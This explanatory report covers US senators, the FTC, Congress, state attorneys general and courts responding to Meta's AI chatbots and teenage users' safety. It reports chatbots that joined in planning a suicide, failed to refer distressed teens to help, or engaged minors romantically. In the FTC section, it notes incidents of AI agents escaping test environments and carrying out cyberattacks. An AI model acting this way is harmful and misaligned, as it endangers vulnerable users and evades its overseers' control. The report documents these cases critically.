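Four days later Hawley also signed a letter from ten senators, eight Democrats and two Republicans. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, signed first. In the letter, which Schatz's office posted, the senators asked Meta eleven questions and requested answers by 1 September. They asked Meta to promise, for example, that its chatbots would not attempt romance with children and that it would not target advertising at under-18s. They also asked for information, such as which teams had approved the original rules and how long Meta thought a minor should spend with a chatbot.

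The ninth question comes closest to the parent alerts Meta launched eleven months later. The senators asked whether Meta had "mental health referral protocols" for children whose chats suggested a danger of self-harm and, if so, for a description of them. A useful description would cover what counts as a sign of risk, who acts on it and where the child is referred.

The senators' wording was broad. A referral could mean a helpline number on a screen or a counselor's call to the family. The senators did not mention parents, and they asked whether a procedure existed rather than how often it worked. Meta could have replied that its chatbot was meant to direct teenagers to crisis lines, although Common Sense Media reported nine days after the letter that the chatbot often failed to.

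Meta announced interim changes at the end of August, just before the senators' deadline. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway as saying that the company was training its AIs not to engage with teenagers on subjects such as suicide and self-harm, but "to guide them to expert resources". This is a kind of referral, so it partly answers the ninth question, though Meta may not have intended it to. Neither Meta nor the senators appears to have published a formal reply.

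If the senators asked again in December 2026, Meta could describe a fuller procedure that ends with an alert to a supervising parent. But the alert refers the teenager to a parent rather than a mental health service, and families who don't use supervision get no referral beyond the chatbot's own reply. A clinician would probably also want to see the criteria for sending an alert, which Meta has not published.

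### Senator Markey's request to end access

Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged Meta on 8 September 2025 to stop letting anyone under 18 use its chatbots until it could adequately demonstrate that the chatbots would not put children's privacy and safety at risk (Markey, 2025). He had first asked for this in September 2023, and he complained that Meta had disregarded the request.

Meta had at least answered the 2023 letter. Kevin Martin, one of its vice presidents, replied within a month and confirmed that the company trained its models on teenagers' conversations. By Senator Markey's account, though, Meta ignored his question about whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young users.

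Markey asked for that research again, with a deadline of 29 September. He also requested a copy of the standards and a commitment not to train chatbots on young users' data, and asked whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation if a user said they were under 13.

Meta met part of Markey's main demand in January 2026, when it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters. But it kept Meta AI available to them and designed the July alerts on the assumption that they would keep using it. The alerts could support the safety case Markey asked for, but only if Meta published evidence that they work. They don't address his complaint about privacy and may worsen the problem, since a human reviewer can now read a conversation that a teenager believed was private.

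### The September hearing and the wider demand

At a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee on 16 September 2025, three parents testified about harm to their children. eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* recounted two of the cases. Megan Garcia blamed Character.AI for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the family of a 16-year-old boy alleged that ChatGPT had coached him into suicide. Neither case involved a Meta product. Torney presented the evidence about Meta AI, which came from Common Sense Media's tests.

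Zuckerberg turned down an opportunity to testify, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Two days after the hearing, and a day before Meta's answer to his original letter was due, Hawley sent broader document requests to Meta, Google, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI, with a deadline of 17 October.

In the new letters, Hawley complained that safeguards or parental controls were in many cases "either nonexistent or unworkable". The alerts address this complaint more directly than his others, because they give parents a control that did not exist in September 2025. Whether that control is workable depends on error rates and review times that Meta has not disclosed.

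Hawley also offered the companies confidentiality agreements for proprietary material, so Meta could have given the subcommittee thousands of pages that nobody outside it ever saw. He does not appear to have published any internal documents from Meta or to have subpoenaed the company for them.

### What the FTC ordered Meta to answer

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order companies to file special reports for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. On 11 September 2025 it announced such orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Instagram belongs to Meta but got its own order, probably because the FTC told recipients not to gather information from separately incorporated subsidiaries.

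The commissioners voted 3–0 for the inquiry, but the vote wasn't bipartisan. President Trump had removed the two Democratic members earlier that year (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) called the inquiry a rare rebuke from an administration otherwise friendly to the AI industry. Meta declined to comment on the inquiry and pointed to its August changes.

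News reports helped prompt the study. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* cited media reports that companies had released AI companions without properly evaluating the risks to children. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) quoted Meta's internal standards and said the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later, targeted inquiries showed that a company had broken the law. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) mentioned reports that employees had warned their own companies about the danger to young users. Holyoak had been urging the agency to carry out such a study.

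The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days from delivery to respond and required a company official to swear to the answers. That put the deadline in late October 2025 at the earliest. The deadline may well have been extended, because Tabor (2025), the commission's secretary, invited the companies to discuss timing.

Meta's answers to the FTC had to cover Meta AI as well as its AI characters. The FTC defined a companion product as any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment, all of which Meta AI provides.

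The FTC said it wanted to learn, among other things, what companies do "to apprise users and parents of the risks associated with the products". This means warning families about what a chatbot might do. A parent alert is a different kind of warning, because it concerns one teenager's conversation. Meta could send accurate alerts about every teenager in danger without telling parents how often its chatbot responds badly.

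Other parts of the order are closer to the alerts. The FTC asked each company for:

- its methods of detecting harm after launch, such as classifiers or human review, and the job titles and credentials of the people involved
- the signals in minors' use of the product, including their language, that "trigger review or intervention"
- every measure it had considered or tested to reduce harm, with the test results and its reasons for rejecting any of them
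- its research on parental controls, whether each control was on by default, and how many users had opted in, by age group
- monthly counts of complaints, including reports that a minor had suffered harm or might do so, and any concerns that employees or contractors had raised

The FTC counted parental controls and automatic referrals to suicide-prevention services among the measures to reduce harm. Full answers about the alerts would therefore reveal several details Meta has not made public, such as who the reviewers are and how many families use supervision. They might also show whether Meta first considered alerts before or after the public pressure.

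But the answers may not cover the alerts as launched. Most questions cover the period from January 2022 until the company has fully complied, so if Meta finished complying before July 2026, it would have had no results from the alerts to report. It should still have disclosed any plans for them, since the FTC asked about measures both in use and under consideration.

The public may not see what Meta wrote, because the FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. It could report, for example, that some companies' detection software misses many warning signs without disclosing whether Meta is one of them.

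### No report and no case so far

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) said that studies of this kind can take years. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that they usually take about five years. He said he had kept the number of companies small so that the report would not describe an industry that had already changed. He expected to release it "sometime next year" (2027), and said the companies were cooperating and data was arriving.

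By early December 2026, the FTC had presumably received at least some of Meta's answers, but it had not published a report or announced any case against Meta arising from the study. Ferguson had signaled as much in June, when he told MLex, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement."

When the FTC does enforce, Ferguson intends to rely on its established powers against deception, unfairness and false advertising. If the promise of human review in Meta's announcement of the alerts turned out to be false, the FTC could treat it as deception. The same law would be much harder to use against a company that had never promised alerts. The FTC could try to argue that leaving them out was unfair to consumers, but Ferguson wants to avoid legal theories made specially for AI.

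The agency has also opened a separate investigation which, unlike the chatbot study, concerns possible violations of the law. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The confirmation followed incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. An official said formal demands for information were possible. Early coverage did not name every company or specify the conduct at issue, as Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) noted, so it is unclear whether Meta is included.

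### What the GUARD Act would require of Meta AI

Congress could go further than the FTC and tell Meta what its chatbot must do. The strictest of the main proposals is the GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue), which Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on 28 October 2025.

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that the maximum penalty would be $100,000 per offense and that every chatbot user would have to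 verify their age.

The age check is the clearest consequence for Meta AI, because it would apply to adults as well as teenagers. Whether the ban would apply is less certain. eWeek described the bill as keeping children off AI chatbots in general, but the sponsors' summaries limit the ban to companions. Meta would presumably argue that a general-purpose assistant is not a companion. That argument is plausible when a teenager asks the assistant about algebra, but less so when a teenager talks to it every night about being lonely.

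The criminal penalties would reach only the worst failures over suicide. A company might be prosecuted if its chatbot joins in planning a suicide, as Meta AI did with one tester, but not if the chatbot only omits a helpline number, because that isn't solicitation. Prosecutors might also have to show what the company knew. *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, from Senator Britt's office, described the offense as requiring knowledge or reckless disregard, at least for sexual content.

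The provisions that the sponsors advertise do not include a duty to notify parents. If the law treated Meta AI as a companion, teenagers would lose access to it and the alerts would protect almost no one. Otherwise, Meta could keep or drop the alerts.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version the same day, which PYMNTS called essentially identical. Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* (2025), a bill tracker, shows that the Senate bill reached that chamber's calendar on 11 May, which makes it eligible for a floor vote but does not schedule one. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill since. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

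### Other federal bills

Later proposals give parents a larger role. On 23 June 2026, Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the SAFE KIDS Act. It would set federal rules requiring chatbot providers to prioritize child safety, privacy and "parental empowerment", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). On 30 July, two weeks after Meta launched its alerts, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill on companion chatbots. It would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

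A law of this kind could require alerts like Meta's, which the GUARD Act would not obviously do. The Kim–Husted bill also shows that Meta's launch did not persuade every senator to leave the matter to the companies.

Chatbots have also become part of a larger argument about children's safety online. The House passed a package of bills by a wide margin on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that Senate versions of some measures differed. On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, which covered addictive design and AI chatbots, among other things. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*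 that the committee's approval of that bill, a long-running Blumenthal proposal and one of the four, was unanimous. The two chambers would still have to agree on a single text.

In mid-September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past Election Day (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley and Blumenthal were then pressing for a vote on another of their bills, which would create a federal program to assess advanced AI systems and isn't specifically about children. In November, nearly every state attorney general was still urging Congress to pass stronger protections for minors online, Law360 reported in *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

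### Free speech, privacy and age checks

Opponents of chatbot rules have a strong precedent in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment fully protects video games and struck down a California law against selling violent ones to minors. The lawyer Keith Fentonmiller argued in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that large language models are legally indistinguishable from video games and social media. He was attacking an FTC proposal about chatbot accuracy, not the GUARD Act, but if he is right, a ban on companions for minors would face the same First Amendment problem as California's law.

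Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, expects companies to make this argument and to struggle with it. He told Medill (2026), Northwestern University's student news service, that chatbots have a "more diluted" speech interest than social media. One defense of that view is that nobody at Meta writes or chooses a particular reply before a teenager reads it. Fentonmiller would answer that Meta's staff make the design choices behind every reply, much as a game studio does.

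A law requiring alerts to parents should be easier to defend on free speech grounds than a ban, because it would not change how the chatbot could answer. But it would raise a separate problem, since the government would be ordering companies to disclose something about a teenager's private conversations.

Age verification is also disputed on practical grounds. A company has to check every user to find the minors, so an adult who wants to ask Meta AI about depression might first have to show an identity document or submit to a face scan. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argued that legislators were copying ineffective ideas from social media, including age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose preferred transparency,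 parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, which would not cut children off from useful tools.

Meta's alerts are close to what Ambrose recommends, but they also show why age checks appeal to the bill's sponsors. A reliable check could extend the alerts to teenagers who gave Meta a false birth date. The sponsors can also cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, though it would be harder to defend in court the same requirement for a chatbot that mostly helps with homework.

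Supporters have mostly argued in public that Congress must act quickly. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, said AI was developing faster than social media had, leaving less time to regulate it. According to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, Moore said the GUARD Act would steer minors toward more in-person interactions. Hawley wrote that no amount of profit could justify harming children.

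None of this resolves the privacy objection. Moore's argument also assumes that a teenager who loses access to a chatbot will turn to a person, but some of those most at risk may have nobody they feel able to talk to. Ferguson told MLex that the debate relied mainly on anecdotes and prominent incidents, and that he hoped the FTC's study would give legislators better evidence. On his schedule, the study will arrive after every bill now before Congress has passed or lapsed.

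## What state attorneys general and the courts did

State attorneys general can sue Meta under existing state consumer protection laws without waiting for Congress. A lawsuit also lets them demand the kind of internal records that Senator Hawley could only request. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other companies about chatbots and children. But the states' cases that reached trial in 2026 mostly concerned Instagram and Facebook as social media. They dated from 2023, well before the press and outside testers examined Meta's chatbots.

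Those cases led to one court order restricting Meta's chatbots, which applies only in New Mexico, and to a settlement covering most of the country. The settlement requires Meta to tell supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for self-harm terms, but apparently not when a teenager discusses self-harm with Meta AI.

### How a state can sue over deception or unfairness

State consumer protection laws ban deceptive business practices, and most of them ban unfair ones too. Broadly, a company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something that matters to their decisions, either by saying something false or by leaving something out. Under a common test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The details vary by state.

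Suppose Meta told parents that its chatbot sends suicidal teenagers to a helpline, but its records showed that it often failed to. A state could sue over the statement without proving that the chatbot had harmed any particular teenager. Parents who sued over their child's death would have to prove that the chatbot helped cause it, which is hard if the teenager had been in distress for months before using it. States can also seek a penalty for each violation. Each penalty may be only a few thousand dollars, but a product with millions of users can produce many violations.

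Meta's usual defense is Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. States try to get around it by suing over product design and the company's own statements. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not bar that state's design claims against Meta, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta would probably find it even harder to use this defense for a chatbot's replies, because its own software generates them.

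In a lawsuit, each side has to give the other relevant internal documents during discovery. The documents usually stay confidential at first and become public when a party files them with the court or shows them at trial, unless the judge seals them. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, noted that the states' claims against Meta relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained through discovery.

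Discovery covers only material relevant to the case, so a suit over feeds and notifications may never uncover Meta's incident reports on its chatbot. A settlement also cuts the process short, and documents the states planned to show at trial may stay private.

### The joint letters on chatbots

The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) sent the letter on 25 August 2025, eleven days after Reuters published Meta's internal chatbot standards. The signatories came from both parties and represented 42 states and two territories. They wrote to about a dozen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, but criticized Meta most sharply.

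Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti, one of the letter's four sponsors, said in his office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) that a company can fix an algorithm that goes astray, but that adopting guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming" was another matter. Meta had put such permission in writing, whereas the other companies might only have released chatbots that misbehaved.

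The attorneys general demanded that companies' policies include guardrails against sexualizing children. According to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, they also argued that conduct that would be illegal for a person is not excusable just because a machine does it. They admitted that government watchdogs had acted too slowly on social media, and warned the companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

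NAAG acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action. The letter could still matter in a later case, because a company that has received such a warning will struggle to argue that it did not know of the danger.

Suicide was a secondary subject of the letter. The attorneys general cited allegations that chatbots had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves or others, but these involved other companies' products. Common Sense Media published its findings about Meta AI and suicide three days after the letter. Meta's parent alerts do little to address the letter's concerns, since they don't cover sexual conversations.

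The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) mentions a second joint letter from 2025, about sycophantic chatbot outputs, which tell users what they want to hear, and delusional ones, which present something false as real or encourage a user's false belief. The letter's subject is closer to the dangers a distressed teenager faces. Meta AI showed both faults in Common Sense Media's November 2025 assessment.

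### New Mexico's verdict and court order

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, sixteen months before The Wall Street Journal published its tests of the chatbots. He brought claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act and for public nuisance. According to the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), Torrez alleged that Meta's design choices and deceptive statements, rather than its users' content, had exposed children to sexual exploitation and other harms.

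The court heard the claims separately, according to the New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A jury in Santa Fe considered the claims under the Unfair Practices Act from 2 February to 24 March 2026. JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026) reports that the state presented evidence that Meta had exposed minors to dangerous content related to self-harm, contrary to its public commitments, and that employees and outside experts had repeatedly warned the company.

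The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The verdict is stronger evidence against Meta than an allegation or a settlement would be, because jurors heard both sides. But the self-harm evidence concerned what young people saw on social media, not how Meta AI responded when a teenager wrote about suicide.

Judge Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury in May. Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine for harms to a whole community, such as pollution. It lets a judge make the responsible party pay for the cleanup and change its conduct. On 6 August he ruled that Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance in New Mexico. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

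This second ruling is the first in the case to cover AI chatbots. Biedscheid issued a five-year decree requiring chatbot safeguards, limits on notifications, tighter controls on adults' contact with minors and better review of reports of child sexual abuse, according to GDN Online. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Torrez described the chatbot provision to Fortune as a direct ban on romantic and sexualized interactions with minors.

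By that description, the order addresses what the Journal and Reuters uncovered, not what Common Sense Media found about suicide. Meta had already restricted sexual role-play with minors' accounts, but the order goes further in one respect, because Meta can't simply reverse it as it could its own policy.

For now the order protects few teenagers, if any. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the order applies only to children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the features, and that Meta has said it will appeal. Torrez told Good Morning America (2026) that he expected the appeals to last months or years. In April Meta had threatened to withdraw its apps from the state.

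### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, the day after the New Mexico verdict, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a trial over addictive design. PPC Land reported a combined award of $6 million. The jurors had to decide whether the companies had failed to take reasonable care, whereas the Santa Fe jury had to decide whether Meta's business practices broke a consumer protection law.

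This verdict too was about social media, and it is useful mainly as a sign of what private claimants can achieve. Six million dollars is trivial to Meta, and damages alone do not make a company change its product. But many similar cases are pending, including public nuisance suits by more than 1,300 school districts against social media companies, according to GDN Online. Meta could face much larger sums if juries keep agreeing with the claimants.

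### The Oakland trial and the August settlements

The largest case began with a joint investigation of social media that nearly every attorney general supported from 2021 (Colorado Attorney General, *Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta*). The states filed their federal complaint against Meta on 24 October 2023. Thirty-three states took part in that suit (The Texas Tribune, 2026), and nine more attorneys general sued in their own states (PBS, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

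*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) sets out three kinds of allegation against Meta. The states accused the company of making deceptive statements about the risks of its platforms, unfairly using features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. None of these allegations was about a chatbot's answers. The data-collection claim rested on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that states can enforce.

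The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first as a test case. Calvert reported that they sought about $200 billion in penalties and changes to the platforms. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying late on 25 August, and Meta signed a settlement the same day.

The parties had been negotiating for more than two years before they reached the agreement, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). The judge approved it on 26 August by entering a consent judgment, which makes its terms enforceable in court. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Because the trial ended in its second week, no court decided whether the states were right.

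The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta will pay most of it in installments over ten years. About $12.1 billion is guaranteed, and the other $5 billion depends on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and whether the richest of them make comparable payments to the states. PPC Land found that the total includes about $459 million for unrelated claims that Facebook shared users' information with outside companies.

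Texas was not part of this agreement. On the same day, its attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a separate settlement of over $1 billion, which took effect through a parallel consent judgment, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. Meta and some news outlets probably included this payment when they gave a total of about $18 billion. The Texas case included allegations, which Meta denied, that the company had failed to protect young people from harmful content and online predators, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas over $1 billion, overhaul teen features*. The main changes for Texas teenagers are stricter age checks and a two-hour daily limit, similar to those elsewhere.

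### What the settlement requires on self-harm, parents and chatbots

Most of the multistate agreement covers how long teenagers can use Meta's apps and how the apps are designed. Teenagers in the settling states get a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can loosen these restrictions. Meta must also hide like counts from them, silence most notifications during school hours and disable filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

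The agreement does require notices to supervising parents. PPC Land, which went through the text in detail, reported that Meta must notify them:

- when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram or Facebook for terms related to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders
- when a teenager communicates directly with an adult for the first time, in a daily notice that links to the adult's profile
- when Meta identifies an account as likely to blackmail people with intimate images or to behave inappropriately with children
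- when a teenager creates or links another account

The notice about searches, which Meta now sends for both apps, is the part of the settlement most similar to the July alerts. But it would not cover a teenager who never searches for anything and tells Meta AI that she doesn't want to be alive.

The settlement does not seem to regulate such conversations. According to PPC Land, it mentions AI chatbots only to exclude products that are mainly chatbots from its definition of new social media rivals. Torrez complained that the agreement lacked New Mexico's chatbot ban. If this reading is right, Meta could withdraw the July chat alerts without breaking the settlement, but not the search alerts in the settling states.

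Some of the general terms could still affect teenagers who use Meta AI. The agreement bars Meta from making misleading statements about how well its safety features for teenagers work. Meta announced the chat alerts in July, before this ban took effect on 27 August, but the ban could apply if Meta later claims that the alerts reliably identify teenagers at risk. Enforcement would be slow because a majority of a six-office committee of attorneys general must consent to it, and Meta gets 30 days' notice and a chance to propose a correction.

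The age checks could extend the alerts to more teenagers. Within a year, Meta must apply some form of age assurance to every covered user in the settling states. Commercially available methods must not classify more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15, or more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17, as adults. The limits are looser at first for methods that Meta builds itself. A teenager who entered a false birth date is therefore more likely to be placed in a Teen Account, but the alerts won't work until the family sets up supervision.

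The time limits may restrict chatbot use less than they appear to. Messaging does not count toward the two-hour limit, and teenagers can still send messages during the overnight block. If Meta treats a chat with Meta AI as messaging, a teenager could keep talking to the chatbot at 2 a.m., after the rest of Instagram had closed, even though the agreement is meant to protect sleep.

Meta also accepted a target of deciding at least 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours, if the reports are in English or Spanish. It has never offered such a target for the chat alerts, but this one suggests that it can commit to a deadline for reviewing sensitive material.

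An independent auditor will check how Meta carries out most of the agreement and publish a summary of each final report. The auditor should therefore look at the search alerts, but has no obvious duty to examine the chat alerts. The first public summary was more than a year away when the settlement took effect.

Some of the money could help teenagers whom the alerts don't reach. The states may spend it on the national 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline and on crisis lines that young people can text. They may instead spend it on other things, such as after-school programs, so how much the helplines improve depends on each state.

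### Objections to the settlement

Florida and New Mexico were the only states left out of the settlement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*). Torrez called the agreement historic and real progress, but told Fortune he had hoped it would match what New Mexico won in court, including the chatbot ban and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages.

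New Mexico won far more money for its size than the multistate group. Its two awards total $942 million, or roughly $440 for each of its 2.1 million residents. The multistate group represents about 285 million people, so even the maximum payment is only about $60 each. But Meta is contesting New Mexico's judgment and has agreed to pay the other states, so a state that held out for New Mexico's terms might have waited years and lost.

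Torrez's order is more lenient than the settlement on time limits. It allows under-18s 90 hours a month on Meta's platforms, or about three hours a day, while the settlement allows two hours a day by default. His criticism is strongest on chatbots, because New Mexico obtained a restriction on them and the other states seem not to have.

Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, welcomed the overnight block but told Fortune that the settlement was "too focused on offering parents tools rather than restricting harmful features". The same complaint applies to the July alerts, which help only if parents switch them on and respond well, whereas a safer chatbot helps every teenager who uses it. This is a good reason not to accept alerts as a substitute for better replies, but a weak reason to do without them.

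The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, raised the opposite objection. Kate Ruane, who directs its free expression work, said that more choices for families were beneficial, but that the settlement would subject all users to invasive age checks and limit every child's access regardless of individual needs. Calvert described other critics who argued that the states had used the settlement to obtain some changes that would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them.

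The privacy lawyer Phillip Yannella thought advocates and plaintiffs' lawyers were bound to take a maximalist view, and that the changes were steps in the right direction. That seems fair for a case about compulsive social media use, but it is less reassuring for parents worried about chatbots, which the states had never made part of the case.

Meta (2026) said the agreement continued its efforts to empower parents and support teenagers, and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. If they and Snap do, some of Meta's limits will tighten and it may have to pay the remaining $5 billion. But Meta would lose fewer teenagers to apps with looser rules.

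### Chatbots after the settlement

On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Torrez had already been drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to chatbots. Both are signs of intent, but neither is a lawsuit against Meta over its AI.

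The settling states could probably still sue Meta over how Meta AI handled conversations about suicide. They gave up known and unknown claims arising from the conduct in their complaint, which concerned compulsive use, misleading statements and children's data. A suit over the chatbot's conversations would rest on different conduct. Meta might reply that its chatbot is a feature of Instagram and Facebook and that the states have settled their claims about those apps. That argument would be weaker if the states sued over statements Meta made after the settlement about its chatbot.

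The states also kept the right to pursue claims arising from certain investigations into Meta, which Colorado's attorney general listed in a letter dated 25 August. The parties did not attach the letter to the agreement, so the public can't tell whether any of those investigations concern AI.

The Oakland trial opened two years and ten months after the states filed their complaint. At that pace, a suit over Meta AI filed in December 2026 would come to trial in autumn 2029, by which time Meta would probably have replaced the chatbot several times. A quick settlement could bring changes sooner but would reveal less about what Meta knew.

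Families have sued chatbot companies over individual deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI over his. Such suits test whether a company is liable for a chatbot's part in a teenager's death. Causation is usually the hardest issue, because the families have to connect the chatbot's replies to the death, while the company can point to everything else happening in the teenager's life. Conversation records help because they show what the teenager disclosed and how the chatbot answered. They may also show that the company had enough information to raise an alarm.

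Character.AI has since entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which generally pauses lawsuits against a company while a court decides how to deal with its debts. Even a family with a strong case may then have to compete with other creditors for whatever money is left.

In October 2026 a coalition of attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy to preserve their states' rights. They raised concerns about the company's safety practices, its handling of sensitive consumer information and unresolved regulatory issues, according to the Tennessee Attorney General (2026). Teenagers may have confided in the company's chatbots, and records of those conversations can remain after the company closes.

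## What the law requires when a minor tells a chatbot about suicide

The consumer protection laws behind the states' cases against Meta predate chatbots by decades. Since 2025 legislators have passed laws about chatbots themselves, which usually require a company to refer a user who mentions suicide to a crisis service. Far fewer require the company to tell a parent. The US law that comes closest is California's, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, eight weeks after Meta launched its alerts. Its main duties begin in July 2027, and even then a company can usually choose an alternative to telling a parent.

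### Companion chatbots and general assistants

Most of the US laws cover companion chatbots, whereas Meta AI is a general-purpose assistant. Legislators limited the laws this way so that rules for chatbots that act as friends or lovers would not also apply to an airline's booking assistant. But the same program can be both an assistant and a companion. A teenager may use Meta AI to plan a birthday party and later confide in it that nobody came. Whether a law covers Meta AI therefore depends on how that law defines a companion chatbot.

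The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Signs of this include human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it can cover one that the company doesn't market as a friend.

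SB 243 exempts chatbots that people use only for customer service, productivity, research or technical help. Teenagers use Meta AI for more than these purposes. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims thought the bill might cover some chatbots not designed specifically for social interaction. Meta AI is a plausible example because it remembers facts about its users and will discuss their feelings.

New York's 2025 law depends more on what the company intended. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts tools that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Meta would have a better argument here than in California that the law doesn't cover its chatbot. New York could point to Common Sense Media's tests,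 in which Meta AI stored personal facts and raised them again unprompted, but it would still have to show that Meta designed the chatbot to simulate a relationship.

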